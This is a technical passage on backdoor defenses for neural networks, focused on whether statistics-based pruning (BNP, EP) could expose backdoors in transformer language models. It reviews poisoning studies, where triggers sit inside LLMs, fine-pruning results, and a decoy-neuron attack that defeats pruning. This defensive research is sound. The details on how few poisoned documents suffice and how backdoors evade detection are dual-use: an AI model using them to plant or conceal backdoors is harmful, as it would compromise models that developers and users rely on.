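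Wang, Wu and Huang (2022), in *Understanding the Failure of Batch Normalization for Transformers in NLP*, disagree about the cause. In their translation experiments, the transformer with batch norm trained faster than the one with LayerNorm and reached a lower training loss. It fell behind only on validation data, where the network uses stored statistics. They therefore blame the mismatch between training and inference, which they measure as

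```
mean discrepancy = average over batches of  ‖μ_B − μ‖ / ‖σ‖
```

where μ_B holds the batch means of all features, and μ and σ hold the means and standard deviations over the whole training set. A similar formula covers the standard deviations. At the end of training, the two discrepancies averaged 0.8% and 0.9% in an image network and 2.8% and 4.1% in the transformer.

Wang and colleagues tried to get a better estimate of the stored statistics by freezing the weights and recomputing them over two more passes through the data. The translation scores hardly changed (from 34.0 to 33.8 in one model and from 34.8 to 34.9 in another). This suggests that the moving average was already accurate and that the problem was how much individual batches differed from it.

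The two papers also disagree about whether batch norm fails in language modelling. For translation, the table gives BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). For language modelling, it gives perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next word (lower is better).

| Dataset | LayerNorm, both papers | Batch norm, Shen and colleagues | Batch norm, Wang and colleagues |
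|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT14, translation (BLEU) | 35.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 |
| PTB, language modelling (perplexity) | 53.2 | 60.7 | 45.9 |
| WikiText-103, language modelling (perplexity) | 20.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |

Both papers found batch norm worse than LayerNorm for translation. In language modelling, Shen and colleagues found it much worse and Wang and colleagues found it much better, even though they used the same datasets and reported identical LayerNorm scores. The position of the normalization layer does not explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues placed it before each attention block and MLP, and Wang and colleagues found that batch norm beat LayerNorm whether the layer came before or after. Shen and colleagues also added a scaling step before each normalization layer, but it is unclear whether that matters.

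Wang and colleagues' results fit their explanation. In the last batch-norm layer, the mean and variance discrepancies added up to about 38% on WMT16, a larger translation dataset where batch norm lost 2.1 BLEU points, but only about 5% on WikiText-103. Penalizing the discrepancy in the training loss let batch norm match or beat LayerNorm in 17 of 20 settings, though not on WMT16.

The argument that batch norm cannot work in a language model is therefore weak. But these models had only three or six layers, and PTB has fewer than a million tokens, so the results may not hold for a large modern model. LayerNorm avoids the mismatch without a penalty term to tune, which is reason enough for a developer to prefer it.

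### The type of normalization matters, not attention

Whether a network keeps running statistics depends on its normalization layer, not on whether it uses attention. Image networks with batch norm are usually convolutional, and language models with LayerNorm or RMSNorm use attention, but several networks break this pattern. ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), is purely convolutional but uses LayerNorm, so it has no running statistics. The paper reports that replacing batch norm with LayerNorm in an ordinary ResNet makes it less accurate. After the other changes that led to ConvNeXt, the same replacement slightly improved accuracy, to 81.5% on ImageNet. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025) switched back to batch norm to make the network faster, which brings back the running statistics.

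Transformers can also have batch norm. Shen et al. and Wang et al. trained models with both attention and running statistics, and some hybrid vision transformers, which combine convolutions with attention, keep batch norm.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) shows a similar pattern in a different task. It tested Tent, a method that adjusts a trained network to new data during use. Tent was more stable on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with LayerNorm, than on a ResNet with batch norm, though it still failed in several cases. The same was true of a vision transformer with LayerNorm. ConvNeXt therefore behaved more like the transformer than like the ResNet, but this comparison does not isolate the normalization layer, because ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

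Whatever a model's architecture, a defender can check whether BNP can run on it by looking for running statistics in the model file.

### Backdoor defenses on vision transformers

Networks without running statistics are no safer from backdoors. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) poisoned less than 10% of the training images and compared two vision transformers with three convolutional networks in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.47% for the standard vision transformer and 97.17% for ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, the rates were 98.02% and 96.16%.

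A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Their defense randomly deletes or shuffles these patches and checks whether the prediction changes, without using stored statistics. On CIFAR-10, deleting nearly half of an image only slightly reduced the transformer's clean accuracy, but deleting even a little sharply reduced the ASR of a small patch trigger. For triggers spread over the whole image, shuffling sharply reduced clean accuracy but barely changed the ASR. A defender can use these differences to detect triggered images. The convolutional networks did not show these patterns as clearly.

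Defenses developed on convolutional networks often do worse on vision transformers. Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses, not including BNP, on three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, many of the defenses did worst on ViT-B/16. For example, Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, many defenses preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy but considerably reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy.

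Stronger attacks do not seem to explain the gap in Trap and Replace's results. Without a defense, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 averages about 75% over the five attacks for DenseNet-121 and about 77% for ViT-B/16. But individual attacks differ far more. Blended reached 99.46% on ViT-B/16 but only 37% to 51% on the convolutional networks, so a defense that works poorly against Blended could look worse on the transformer for that reason alone.

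The pattern did not hold on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger photographs. Most defenses failed on every architecture, either leaving a high ASR or sharply reducing the network's accuracy. NAD, which had given the best overall results on the convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, reduced accuracy to almost zero. The exception was Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data. It kept the ASR at or below about 1% with an accuracy of 66% to 80%, and ViT-B/16 was among the networks it worked best on. But Metasift needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the model cannot use it.

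None of the 16 defenses compares stored statistics with clean ones, so the lack of running statistics cannot explain why they did worse on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which may suit convolutional networks better. They acknowledge that this probably understates what several defenses can do.

### Transformers that do store averages

A few transformers do store averages of their activations. A defender who finds these averages needs to know who computed them and on what data, because BNP's comparison works only if they come from the training that created the backdoor.

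PowerNorm, the replacement for batch norm that Shen and colleagues propose, comes closest. It does not subtract a mean, and it divides each feature by a running root mean square:

```
ψ² ← α · ψ² + (1 − α) · (average of x² over the tokens in the batch)
```

The trainer computes ψ² on the training data and saves one value for each feature. If the data are poisoned, ψ² is the kind of poisoned statistic that BNP needs. In the worked example for BNP, the backdoor neuron has an average square of 1 on clean inputs and 26 on triggered ones, so with 10% triggered inputs the stored ψ² would be 3.5. PowerNorm beat LayerNorm in Shen and colleagues' experiments, with a perplexity of 17.9 on WikiText-103. When Wang and colleagues tried PowerNorm, training failed on several tasks without the extra scaling step, and on one translation task even with it.

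Baroni and colleagues added stored averages to models that someone else had trained. To make OpenAI's GPT-2 models easier to interpret, they replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant. The constant was the average standard deviation over the tokens in a batch or, for the two largest models, a moving average over batches. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned after each removal, for 300 to 800 steps in total. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.03.

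In this method, whoever removes the LayerNorm layers computes the constants from their own fine-tuning text. Baroni and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. If the fine-tuning text does not contain the trigger, the constants describe only clean inputs, even when the original training data were poisoned. A defender could already measure the statistics of clean inputs.

There are also very few of these constants. Baroni and colleagues treat the inputs to the MLP and to two parts of the attention block separately, which gives 37 constants for the 12-layer version of GPT-2, whereas a ResNet-18 stores a mean and a variance for each of about 4,800 channels. If one token in ten had the features (2, 4, 6, 28) from the earlier example and the rest had (2, 4, 6, 8), the constant would be 3.06 instead of 2.24, but you couldn't tell from it that the fourth feature caused the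 increase. Ordinary tokens can also raise the constant. In GPT-2, the first token of a text and the end-of-text token consistently have a larger spread than the others.

TaperNorm computes its constants during the original training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, wanted faster models, so they start with ordinary RMSNorm or LayerNorm and gradually replace it with a fixed scaling. For RMSNorm, the constant for each layer is

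```
c = E[ ‖γx‖² / r ] / E[ ‖γx‖² ]
```

where γx is the token's features multiplied by their gains. This is a weighted average of 1/r in which tokens with large features count more. The trainer estimates both averages from the training data, so poisoned examples can affect c.

However, when Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models from scratch, they fixed c after the first 5% of training. The network may not have learned the backdoor by then. Each layer again has only one constant. For the most speed, the developer then multiplies c into the next layer's weights, so the file no longer stores it separately.

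Quantized models can store a different kind of summary. Quantization represents a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A common way to store an activation x in 8 bits is to divide it by a scale s and round to a whole number between −127 and 127, with

```
s = max|x| / 127
```

Some systems compute the scale s for each input and don't save it. Others fix s in advance. To do this, whoever quantizes the model usually runs a small sample of ordinary text through the model and saves the resulting scales. That person may have had no part in training the model, and if the sample doesn't include the trigger, the saved scales contain no trace of the trigger.

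Some developers instead simulate quantization during training and track the range of the activations. If the training data are poisoned, the saved scale can reflect triggered inputs. A maximum is more sensitive to rare inputs than a mean. In the earlier example, a single token with a feature of 28 would raise s from 0.063 to 0.220, however many ordinary tokens there were. But a rare harmless token could do the same, and developers often smooth or clip the range to keep such outliers from setting the scale. A single scale often covers all the features in a layer, so it would not identify a neuron to prune. None of the vision defenses that work through batch-norm layers uses such a scale.

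## Whether stored statistics would expose a backdoor in a language model

If a language model stored a mean and a variance for every MLP hidden unit during training, as batch norm does for every channel of an image network, a defender with clean text could run BNP on it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this, so the estimates of divergence and noise below are original calculations that apply the mixture formulas for image networks to text. The evidence on where backdoors sit in language models comes from published experiments.

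### Dilution over tokens

The stored statistics would average over tokens, and a trigger usually takes up only a few of them. Suppose 1% of the training sequences contain a trigger that fills 5 of their 500 tokens. The share of affected positions is

```
0.01 × 5/500 = 0.0001 = 0.01%
```

Let one hidden unit shift by five standard deviations at those positions and nowhere else. Its divergence is

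```
KL ≈ 0.0001² × (5²/2 + 5⁴/4) ≈ 0.0000017
```

The same shift gave 0.28 when 10% of the values came from triggered images.

The average sampling noise is about 1/n for n independent clean values, so about 600,000 clean tokens would reduce it to the level of the signal, 0.0000017. About a third of the benign units would still diverge by more than that by chance. In a layer of 10,000 units, the defender would need about 5.5 million tokens to reduce the number of such units to one. Correlation between neighbouring tokens raises these token counts, but clean text is easy to collect.

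A mismatch between the clean text and the training text is harder to deal with, because more text of the same kind doesn't reduce it. A shift of m standard deviations in a benign unit's mean produces a divergence of m²/2, so a shift of only 0.002 standard deviations would hide the backdoor unit. The mean of a unit that responds to French, again by five standard deviations, would shift by that much if French made up 1.00% of the training tokens and 1.04% of the defender's. For comparison, single batches in Wang and colleagues' translation model differed from the average of their own training data by about 0.028 standard deviations.

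The share of affected positions rises if the backdoor also changes the response, because the model trains on the response tokens too. The table is based on an assumed shift of five standard deviations at every affected position.

| Sequences poisoned | Positions affected in each | Share of all positions | KL divergence | Mean shift that would hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 of 500 | 0.002% | 0.00000007 | 0.0004 |
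| 1% | 5 of 500 | 0.01% | 0.0000017 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 250 of 500 | 0.5% | 0.0036 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 250 of 500 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.5 |

With long altered responses and heavy poisoning, the signal is almost half as strong as in the image example. But the units that shift throughout a response may represent the response's content rather than the trigger. If the backdoor switches the output to German, they could be the units for German text, in which case pruning them would damage the model's ordinary German.

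The first row of the table is realistic for at least one model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words, nine tokens in all, that make the model continue an English text in French. From layer 28 of 32 onward, a single position, the last trigger token, carried the signal for the next token. Corrupting the model's internal state there stopped the switch to French, while corrupting it at the other eight trigger tokens had little effect.

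### A fixed number of documents

The examples so far assume that 1% or more of the sequences contain the trigger, but an attacker can succeed with far fewer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

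The Apertus models provide a weak hint of a similar lower limit. Their developers included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, in the pretraining data. In preliminary tests reported in *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could not get the released models to respond reliably to the trigger.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Even if a hidden unit shifted by five standard deviations on all of those tokens, its divergence in the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 0.0000000004. A defender would need over 2 billion clean tokens to reduce the average noise to that level, and a mean shift of 0.00003 standard deviations would hide the unit. As the training set grows, the attacker needs about the same number of documents, but the divergence falls with the square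 of the training set's size.

A moving average would probably miss these documents. If each batch held 4 million tokens, training on 260 billion tokens would take 65,000 batches, and only about one in 260 would contain a poisoned document. At the default momentum, the last 44 batches carry 99% of the weight, and there is about a five in six chance that none of them contains a poisoned document. A plain average over all batches would include every document, but also outdated values from early in training.

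The backdoor itself fades more slowly. The same researchers planted a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so the poisoned share can be much larger. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same number of poisoned examples could therefore make up a large or tiny share of the data, and BNP could work only when the share is large.

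Small batches add their own noise. The researchers used 32 examples per batch. At 500 tokens per example, a moving average would be about as precise as a plain average over 300,000 tokens, so its noise would be about 0.000003. That is twice the signal of a five-token trigger at 1% poisoning, and collecting more clean text would not reduce the noise.

### Where the backdoor sits

BNP also assumes that a few neurons in each layer carry the backdoor. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested how localized backdoors are in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 blocks. They fine-tuned the model on poisoned data and then undid some of the updates, where an "update" is the change in a weight during this fine-tuning.

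| What Li and Kim changed | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| Removed all attention updates | Still works |
| Removed all MLP updates | Gone |
| Removed MLP updates from fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| Removed MLP updates from 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| Removed both MLP and attention updates from 4 to 6 blocks | Gone |
| Shuffled MLP updates between blocks | Still works |

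The paper concludes that many MLP blocks encode the backdoor redundantly and that attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. It also states that activation in any single block can carry through to the output. This is hard to reconcile with its result that removing the updates from 12 blocks ends the backdoor even though the other 20 keep theirs. (The paper's table says 12 or more blocks, while its text says "more than twelve.") The paper reports only whether the backdoor survived, not attack success rates, so it is unclear how much the backdoor had weakened before it disappeared.

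Earlier work on smaller models suggested that backdoors depend mainly on the first few layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned a 24-layer GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters so that the phrase "albert and james" made it produce toxic text. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3 or 4 reduced the attack success rate from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 0.12, while replacing any single module in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. In a toy model with three layers, replacing any one MLP removed the backdoor completely.

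Li and Kim attribute the difference to the setting. They studied instruction-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, whereas Lamparth and Reuel studied text completion in small models. In the larger models, removing the updates from the early layers was not enough, even when the trigger's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the input) stayed fixed during poisoning. Li and Kim interpret both studies as evidence that MLPs matter more than attention.

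Differences in method could also explain some of the disagreement. Replacing an MLP's output with an average removes its whole response to the trigger, including anything it did before the poisoning, while restoring its old weights removes only what the poisoning changed. Lamparth and Reuel's own results also point to some later layers. When they froze one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning, freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing layer 2. The fine-tuning evidently used those later layers when they weren't frozen.

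Redundancy across blocks would not necessarily defeat BNP, which prunes every layer at once. It would make the sensitivity α misleading, but BNP doesn't use α. BNP depends on how many units shift within each layer. Li and Kim's experiments don't show that number, because they remove or keep the updates of entire MLPs. Their purification method resets 3% of MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter one. BNP can prune just under 10% of a layer at u = 3 and about 6% at u = 4, so the larger model's 8% would be within the limit at u = 3 but not at u = 4.

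Some evidence suggests that weakening a small number of units is enough to suppress a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms by weakening only 0.1% of neurons, while keeping 97% of the models' performance on ordinary tasks. They chose neurons whose mean activation on harmful requests with a trigger differed clearly from their mean on ordinary prompts and on harmful requests without the trigger. This criterion resembles BNP's assumption about means. The result is compatible with Li and Kim's finding, since the few neurons could be spread over many blocks.

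However, the method needs a trigger, which the defender finds by searching for tokens that make the model answer harmful requests. Every prompt on the triggered side then contains that trigger, so there is no dilution. The search could instead find a phrase that gets past the model's safety training without using the planted backdoor. In that case, the selected neurons might have more to do with refusing requests than with the backdoor.

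Statistics on MLP units would also not describe individual attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling a single head in a critical layer reduced the ASR by 38% to 60%. Li and Kim also had to treat attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Treating 40% of the MLP channels and two heads left an ASR of 53%, and treating six more heads lowered it to 8%.

In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger to about ten attention heads in early layers, none of which accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. They found no middle-layer MLP that helped produce the French output, but the last layer's MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the heads processing the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language.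 Pruning components that the model also uses for ordinary French would probably reduce clean accuracy. The Gaperon models learned their triggers during pretraining, while Li and Kim's models learned theirs during fine-tuning, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of trigger within one model.

### Single units and directions

A network can also represent a trigger as a pattern across many units. The trigger then shifts the activations along a direction that need not align with any single unit.

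Suppose 25 hidden units vary independently on clean text, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the trigger raises every one of them by 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √25 = 5 and rises by 25, which is five standard deviations, so a plot of the sum on clean and triggered text would show two separate groups of values. A plot of any single unit would show only one hump, because each unit shifts by just one standard deviation, and two Gaussians of equal variance that are less than two standard deviations apart always merge.

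| | One unit shifts by 5 | Each of 25 units shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the sum, in its own standard deviations | – | 5 |
| KL per unit, 10% of values affected | 0.28 | 0.0064 |
| KL per unit, 0.01% of values affected | 0.0000017 | 0.0000000075 |

Most of the signal in a strong backdoor neuron comes from its inflated variance. When 25 units share the shift, much of the signal is instead in the covariances, which measure how the units vary together. But batch norm stores only each unit's own mean and variance. Storing every variance and covariance for a layer with 10,000 hidden units would take about 50 million numbers.

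If all 25 units shift equally and the other units in the layer barely shift, BNP might still rank the 25 at the top. But the divergences are so small that a slight mismatch in the text would be enough to push benign units above them.

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) introduces NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights to remove a known trigger's effect. It found that a single direction largely captured the backdoor, which suggests that directions matter in practice. But that direction could still lie mostly along a few units, so the result doesn't settle how widely a backdoor spreads across units.

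Kulumba and colleagues found that a signal can also be hard to recognize along the obvious direction. They trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's internal activations. In much of the middle and later layers, these classifiers labelled triggered text as English, even though disrupting the last trigger position at any layer stopped the switch to French. The researchers suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the ordinary French direction, but acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in those layers.

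Antoun and colleagues looked for more useful directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. They tested whether a feature was active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text, and then whether removing it stopped the language switch. Features from MLP and attention outputs often detected the trigger very reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Features from the residual stream, the running sum to which each attention block and MLP adds its output, were much better at controlling it.

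This result is a problem for BNP's assumption that the channels that shift are the ones that cause the backdoor. It doesn't test that assumption directly, because the MLP features are directions in the block's output, not individual hidden units. But it shows that an internal signal can identify a trigger almost perfectly and still be a poor target for pruning.

### The shape of the activations

Zheng and colleagues model a benign neuron's values as a single Gaussian. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted activations in three blocks of LLaMA-3-8B on ordinary web text. Activations entering the attention blocks and MLPs looked roughly Gaussian, while those inside looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Some also had extreme outliers. *Expected Attention* (2025) also found roughly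 Gaussian activations before the MLPs, with a few heavy-tailed outliers.

These plots pool many units, so they do not show the shape of any one unit's distribution. Pooling Gaussians of different widths produces heavy tails, and the right mix of widths gives exactly a Laplace distribution. Each activation inside LLaMA's MLPs is also the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. The pre-activations, which are closer to what batch norm records in an image network, could be more nearly Gaussian.

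If individual units do have heavy tails, the KL score becomes noisier. A standard measure of tail weight is kurtosis, which *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses to study outliers in language models. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and a Laplace distribution 6. For a benign unit with kurtosis κ, the average noise in the divergence is

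```
1/(2n) + (κ − 1)/(4n)
```

This gives 1/n for a Gaussian, 1.75/n for a Laplace distribution, and about 25/n for a unit with a kurtosis of 100. A kurtosis of 100 would raise the token count in the first example from 600,000 to about 15 million.

Heavy tails would be a bigger problem for EP. A Laplace distribution has a differential entropy about 0.07 below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. A trigger that shifts an otherwise Gaussian unit by five standard deviations at 0.01% of positions lowers its entropy by less than 0.0005. EP compares each unit with the rest of its layer, so it could still work if all the units' distributions had the same shape, but ordinary differences in shape would easily hide such a small change.

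Rare values are also normal in language. EP could wrongly prune a unit that responds only to an unusual surname, just as it could wrongly prune a horse neuron in an image network. BNP could make the same mistake, unless the surname was about as common in the clean text as in the training text.

### Which assumptions would fail

Adding stored statistics to a language model would not make BNP work if the trigger were short or only a few hundred pretraining documents were poisoned. Too few positions would contain the trigger, and no realistic clean text would match the training data closely enough. Both problems would remain even if each backdoor were confined to one unit with perfectly Gaussian activations.

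The evidence against the other assumptions is weaker. Backdoors can span many blocks, but a small share of the neurons may still control them. A trigger can shift many units slightly, but it is unknown how often it does so without shifting any single unit by a large amount. Non-Gaussian activations would seriously weaken EP, but would only add noise to BNP's comparison of means and variances.

BNP would have its best chance after fine-tuning on a small, heavily poisoned dataset in which the backdoor changes long responses. If 10% of the sequences were poisoned and the backdoor affected half of each, the divergence of 0.13 could still be detectable when the clean text differed moderately from the training text. The lack of stored statistics could then be the main obstacle, provided that individual units shift strongly and pruning them stops the backdoor.

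## Rebuilding the statistics from training data or clean text

A defender who has the suspect fine-tuning data can make BNP's comparison even if the model stores no running statistics. They can run the data through the finished model and measure each hidden unit's mean and variance, which a batch-norm layer would have approximated during training, then compare these with the same measurements on clean text. With only clean text, a defender can learn much less about which units respond to a trigger.

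### Rerunning the fine-tuning data

For a transformer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Freeze the weights and format every training example as the trainer did, with the same chat template and maximum length.
2. Feed in each prompt together with its target response, instead of letting the model write its own. The altered responses in poisoned examples then pass through the model too.
3. For every MLP hidden unit, record the pre-activation at each token. Keep only the count n, the sum S and the sum of squares Q.
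4. Compute the unit's mean S/n and variance Q/n − (S/n)².
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on clean text.
6. For BNP, compute each unit's KL divergence and prune the units above their layer's threshold. For EP, skip step 5 and pass over the training data a second time to build a histogram of each unit's standardized values, which gives its entropy.
7. Check the pruned model's accuracy on clean examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

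Each hidden unit in a gated MLP like LLaMA's multiplies two numbers, and a trigger could change either one, so the defender should score both.

These statistics are in some ways better than the ones batch norm stores. They all come from the final weights, and every example counts equally, so later clean training does not erase the poisoned examples from the average. An attacker also cannot falsify them by editing the model file. But they can expose a backdoor only if the data contains the trigger. Rerunning a fine-tuning set will not expose a backdoor planted in pretraining or by editing weights, and a dishonest supplier could provide a cleaned copy of the data.

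Nobody seems to have published a test of BNP or EP on a language model. The closest precedent is *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which analyses a network's activations on its own training data to find poisoned examples rather than neurons to prune. A defender who trusts the results can delete those examples and fine-tune the original model again. Scoring neurons makes more sense when retraining is too expensive or the original model is unavailable.

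### Taking the maximum over each sequence

The earlier estimate for a language model averaged over all tokens, as a batch-norm layer would, so a five-token trigger barely affected it. A defender who reruns the data can instead take each unit's maximum over each sequence, as EP does over each image. If 1% of the sequences contain the trigger, 1% of the maxima reflect it, however short the trigger is.

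If the same hidden unit has independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean text, its maximum over 500 tokens averages about 3.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. If a trigger raises the unit's value by 5 on five of those tokens, the maximum averages about 6.2.

| What the defender records | Share of values affected | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.01% | 0.0000017 |
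| Maximum of each sequence | 1% | 0.06 |

The gain depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the unit's values follow a Laplace distribution, ordinary text already produces large maxima, and the divergence falls to about 0.0006. The maximum also misses a trigger that pushes a unit's value down, so the defender should record the minimum too.

Sequence length also matters, because longer texts have higher maxima. If the training sequences had 500 tokens and the clean ones 1,000, a benign Gaussian unit would diverge by about 0.15, more than the backdoor unit does. The defender therefore has to cut the training and clean sequences to the same length.

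### What clean text alone can show

A unit that responds to a trigger can have exactly the same mean and variance on clean text as one that does not, and the defender cannot distinguish the two with any amount of clean text.

There is some evidence that this problem arises in practice. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured attention entropy, which is high when an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text. On clean inputs, the average entropy over all heads was about the same in clean and backdoored models. This average could hide a change in a few heads, so a more sensitive test might still find a difference.

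A defender can use clean text to measure how active each unit usually is and what range its values normally stay in. Some defenses prune the units that are rarely active, and others flag inputs that push units outside their normal range.

### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed removing the neurons that are least active on clean inputs. In a backdoored face-recognition network, they saw neurons that were almost inactive on clean images but responded to the trigger, a pair of sunglasses. The defender measures each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, prunes the least active first, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen level. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean data.

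Pruning the last convolutional layer of three networks without fine-tuning, with accuracy allowed to fall by about 4%, reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

However, a backdoor does not have to use quiet neurons, as Liu and colleagues showed with an attack designed to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet neurons and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then puts the quiet neurons back as decoys, which the defender prunes first. In the face network, accuracy was below 23% by the time pruning weakened this backdoor.

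Fine-tuning helps here because clean inputs also activate the backdoor neurons, so gradient descent changes their weights. In the ordinary attack, clean inputs barely activate those neurons, so fine-tuning may leave their weights unchanged. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
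| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, with decoys | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

"Quiet" is harder to define in a language model. These image networks use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. A hidden unit in a gated MLP can output large positive and negative values, so a very active unit can average zero. The average absolute value would be a safer measure.

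### Pruning studies on language models

Fine-pruning has done worse on text. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tried it on BERT, a transformer used mostly to classify text. Most triggers worked as well as before until 30% of the neurons had been pruned, by which point accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. With 50% pruned, accuracy was 65% and two of the nine triggers still worked.

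In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared their defense with several others, including fine-pruning, using five attacks on two classification tasks. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 21% to 39% on BERT and 32% to 58% on Llama2-7B, even though the undefended ASR was lower on Llama2-7B than on BERT. They did not test fine-pruning on text generation.

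A defender also has to decide when to stop pruning. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that fine-pruning removed a backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers pruned until the backdoor was gone, and a defender without the trigger cannot tell when that happens. Clean accuracy fell steadily during pruning, which suggests that clean and triggered inputs used the same neurons. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses a rule that a defender could follow without the trigger, which is to prune as many neurons as possible, between 10% and 95%, while keeping the loss on the ordinary task within 2.5%.

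In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune. Despite the title, they tested only BERT, which classified film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The two attacks were HiddenKiller, whose trigger is an unusual sentence structure, and StyleBkd, whose trigger is a literary style such as that of the Bible. The defender had about 60,000 clean labelled sentences and fine-tuned the model after pruning.

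The table gives, in percent, clean accuracy and then the label flip rate, which is the share of negative sentences that the model classifies as positive. PURE is an earlier method that prunes attention heads with low variance and then adjusts the attention of the remaining heads.

| Defense | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91.94 / 41.73 | 92.26 / 35.37 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 91.53 / 33.35 | 91.29 / 28.22 |
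| PURE | 91.55 / 34.53 | 91.67 / 29.53 |
| Prune heads with the smallest loss gradients | 91.61 / 31.71 | 91.32 / 30.29 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 92.69 / 33.62 | 90.96 / 31.56 |
| Prune heads with the lowest variance, more in deeper layers | 92.55 / 37.35 | 92.53 / 33.01 |
| Combine several randomly pruned models | 92.42 / 37.54 | 92.60 / 32.31 |
| Reinforcement learning chooses the heads | 92.70 / 35.54 | 92.83 / 28.11 |
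| Prune heads with the lowest uncertainty | 92.61 / 37.37 | 92.59 / 29.52 |

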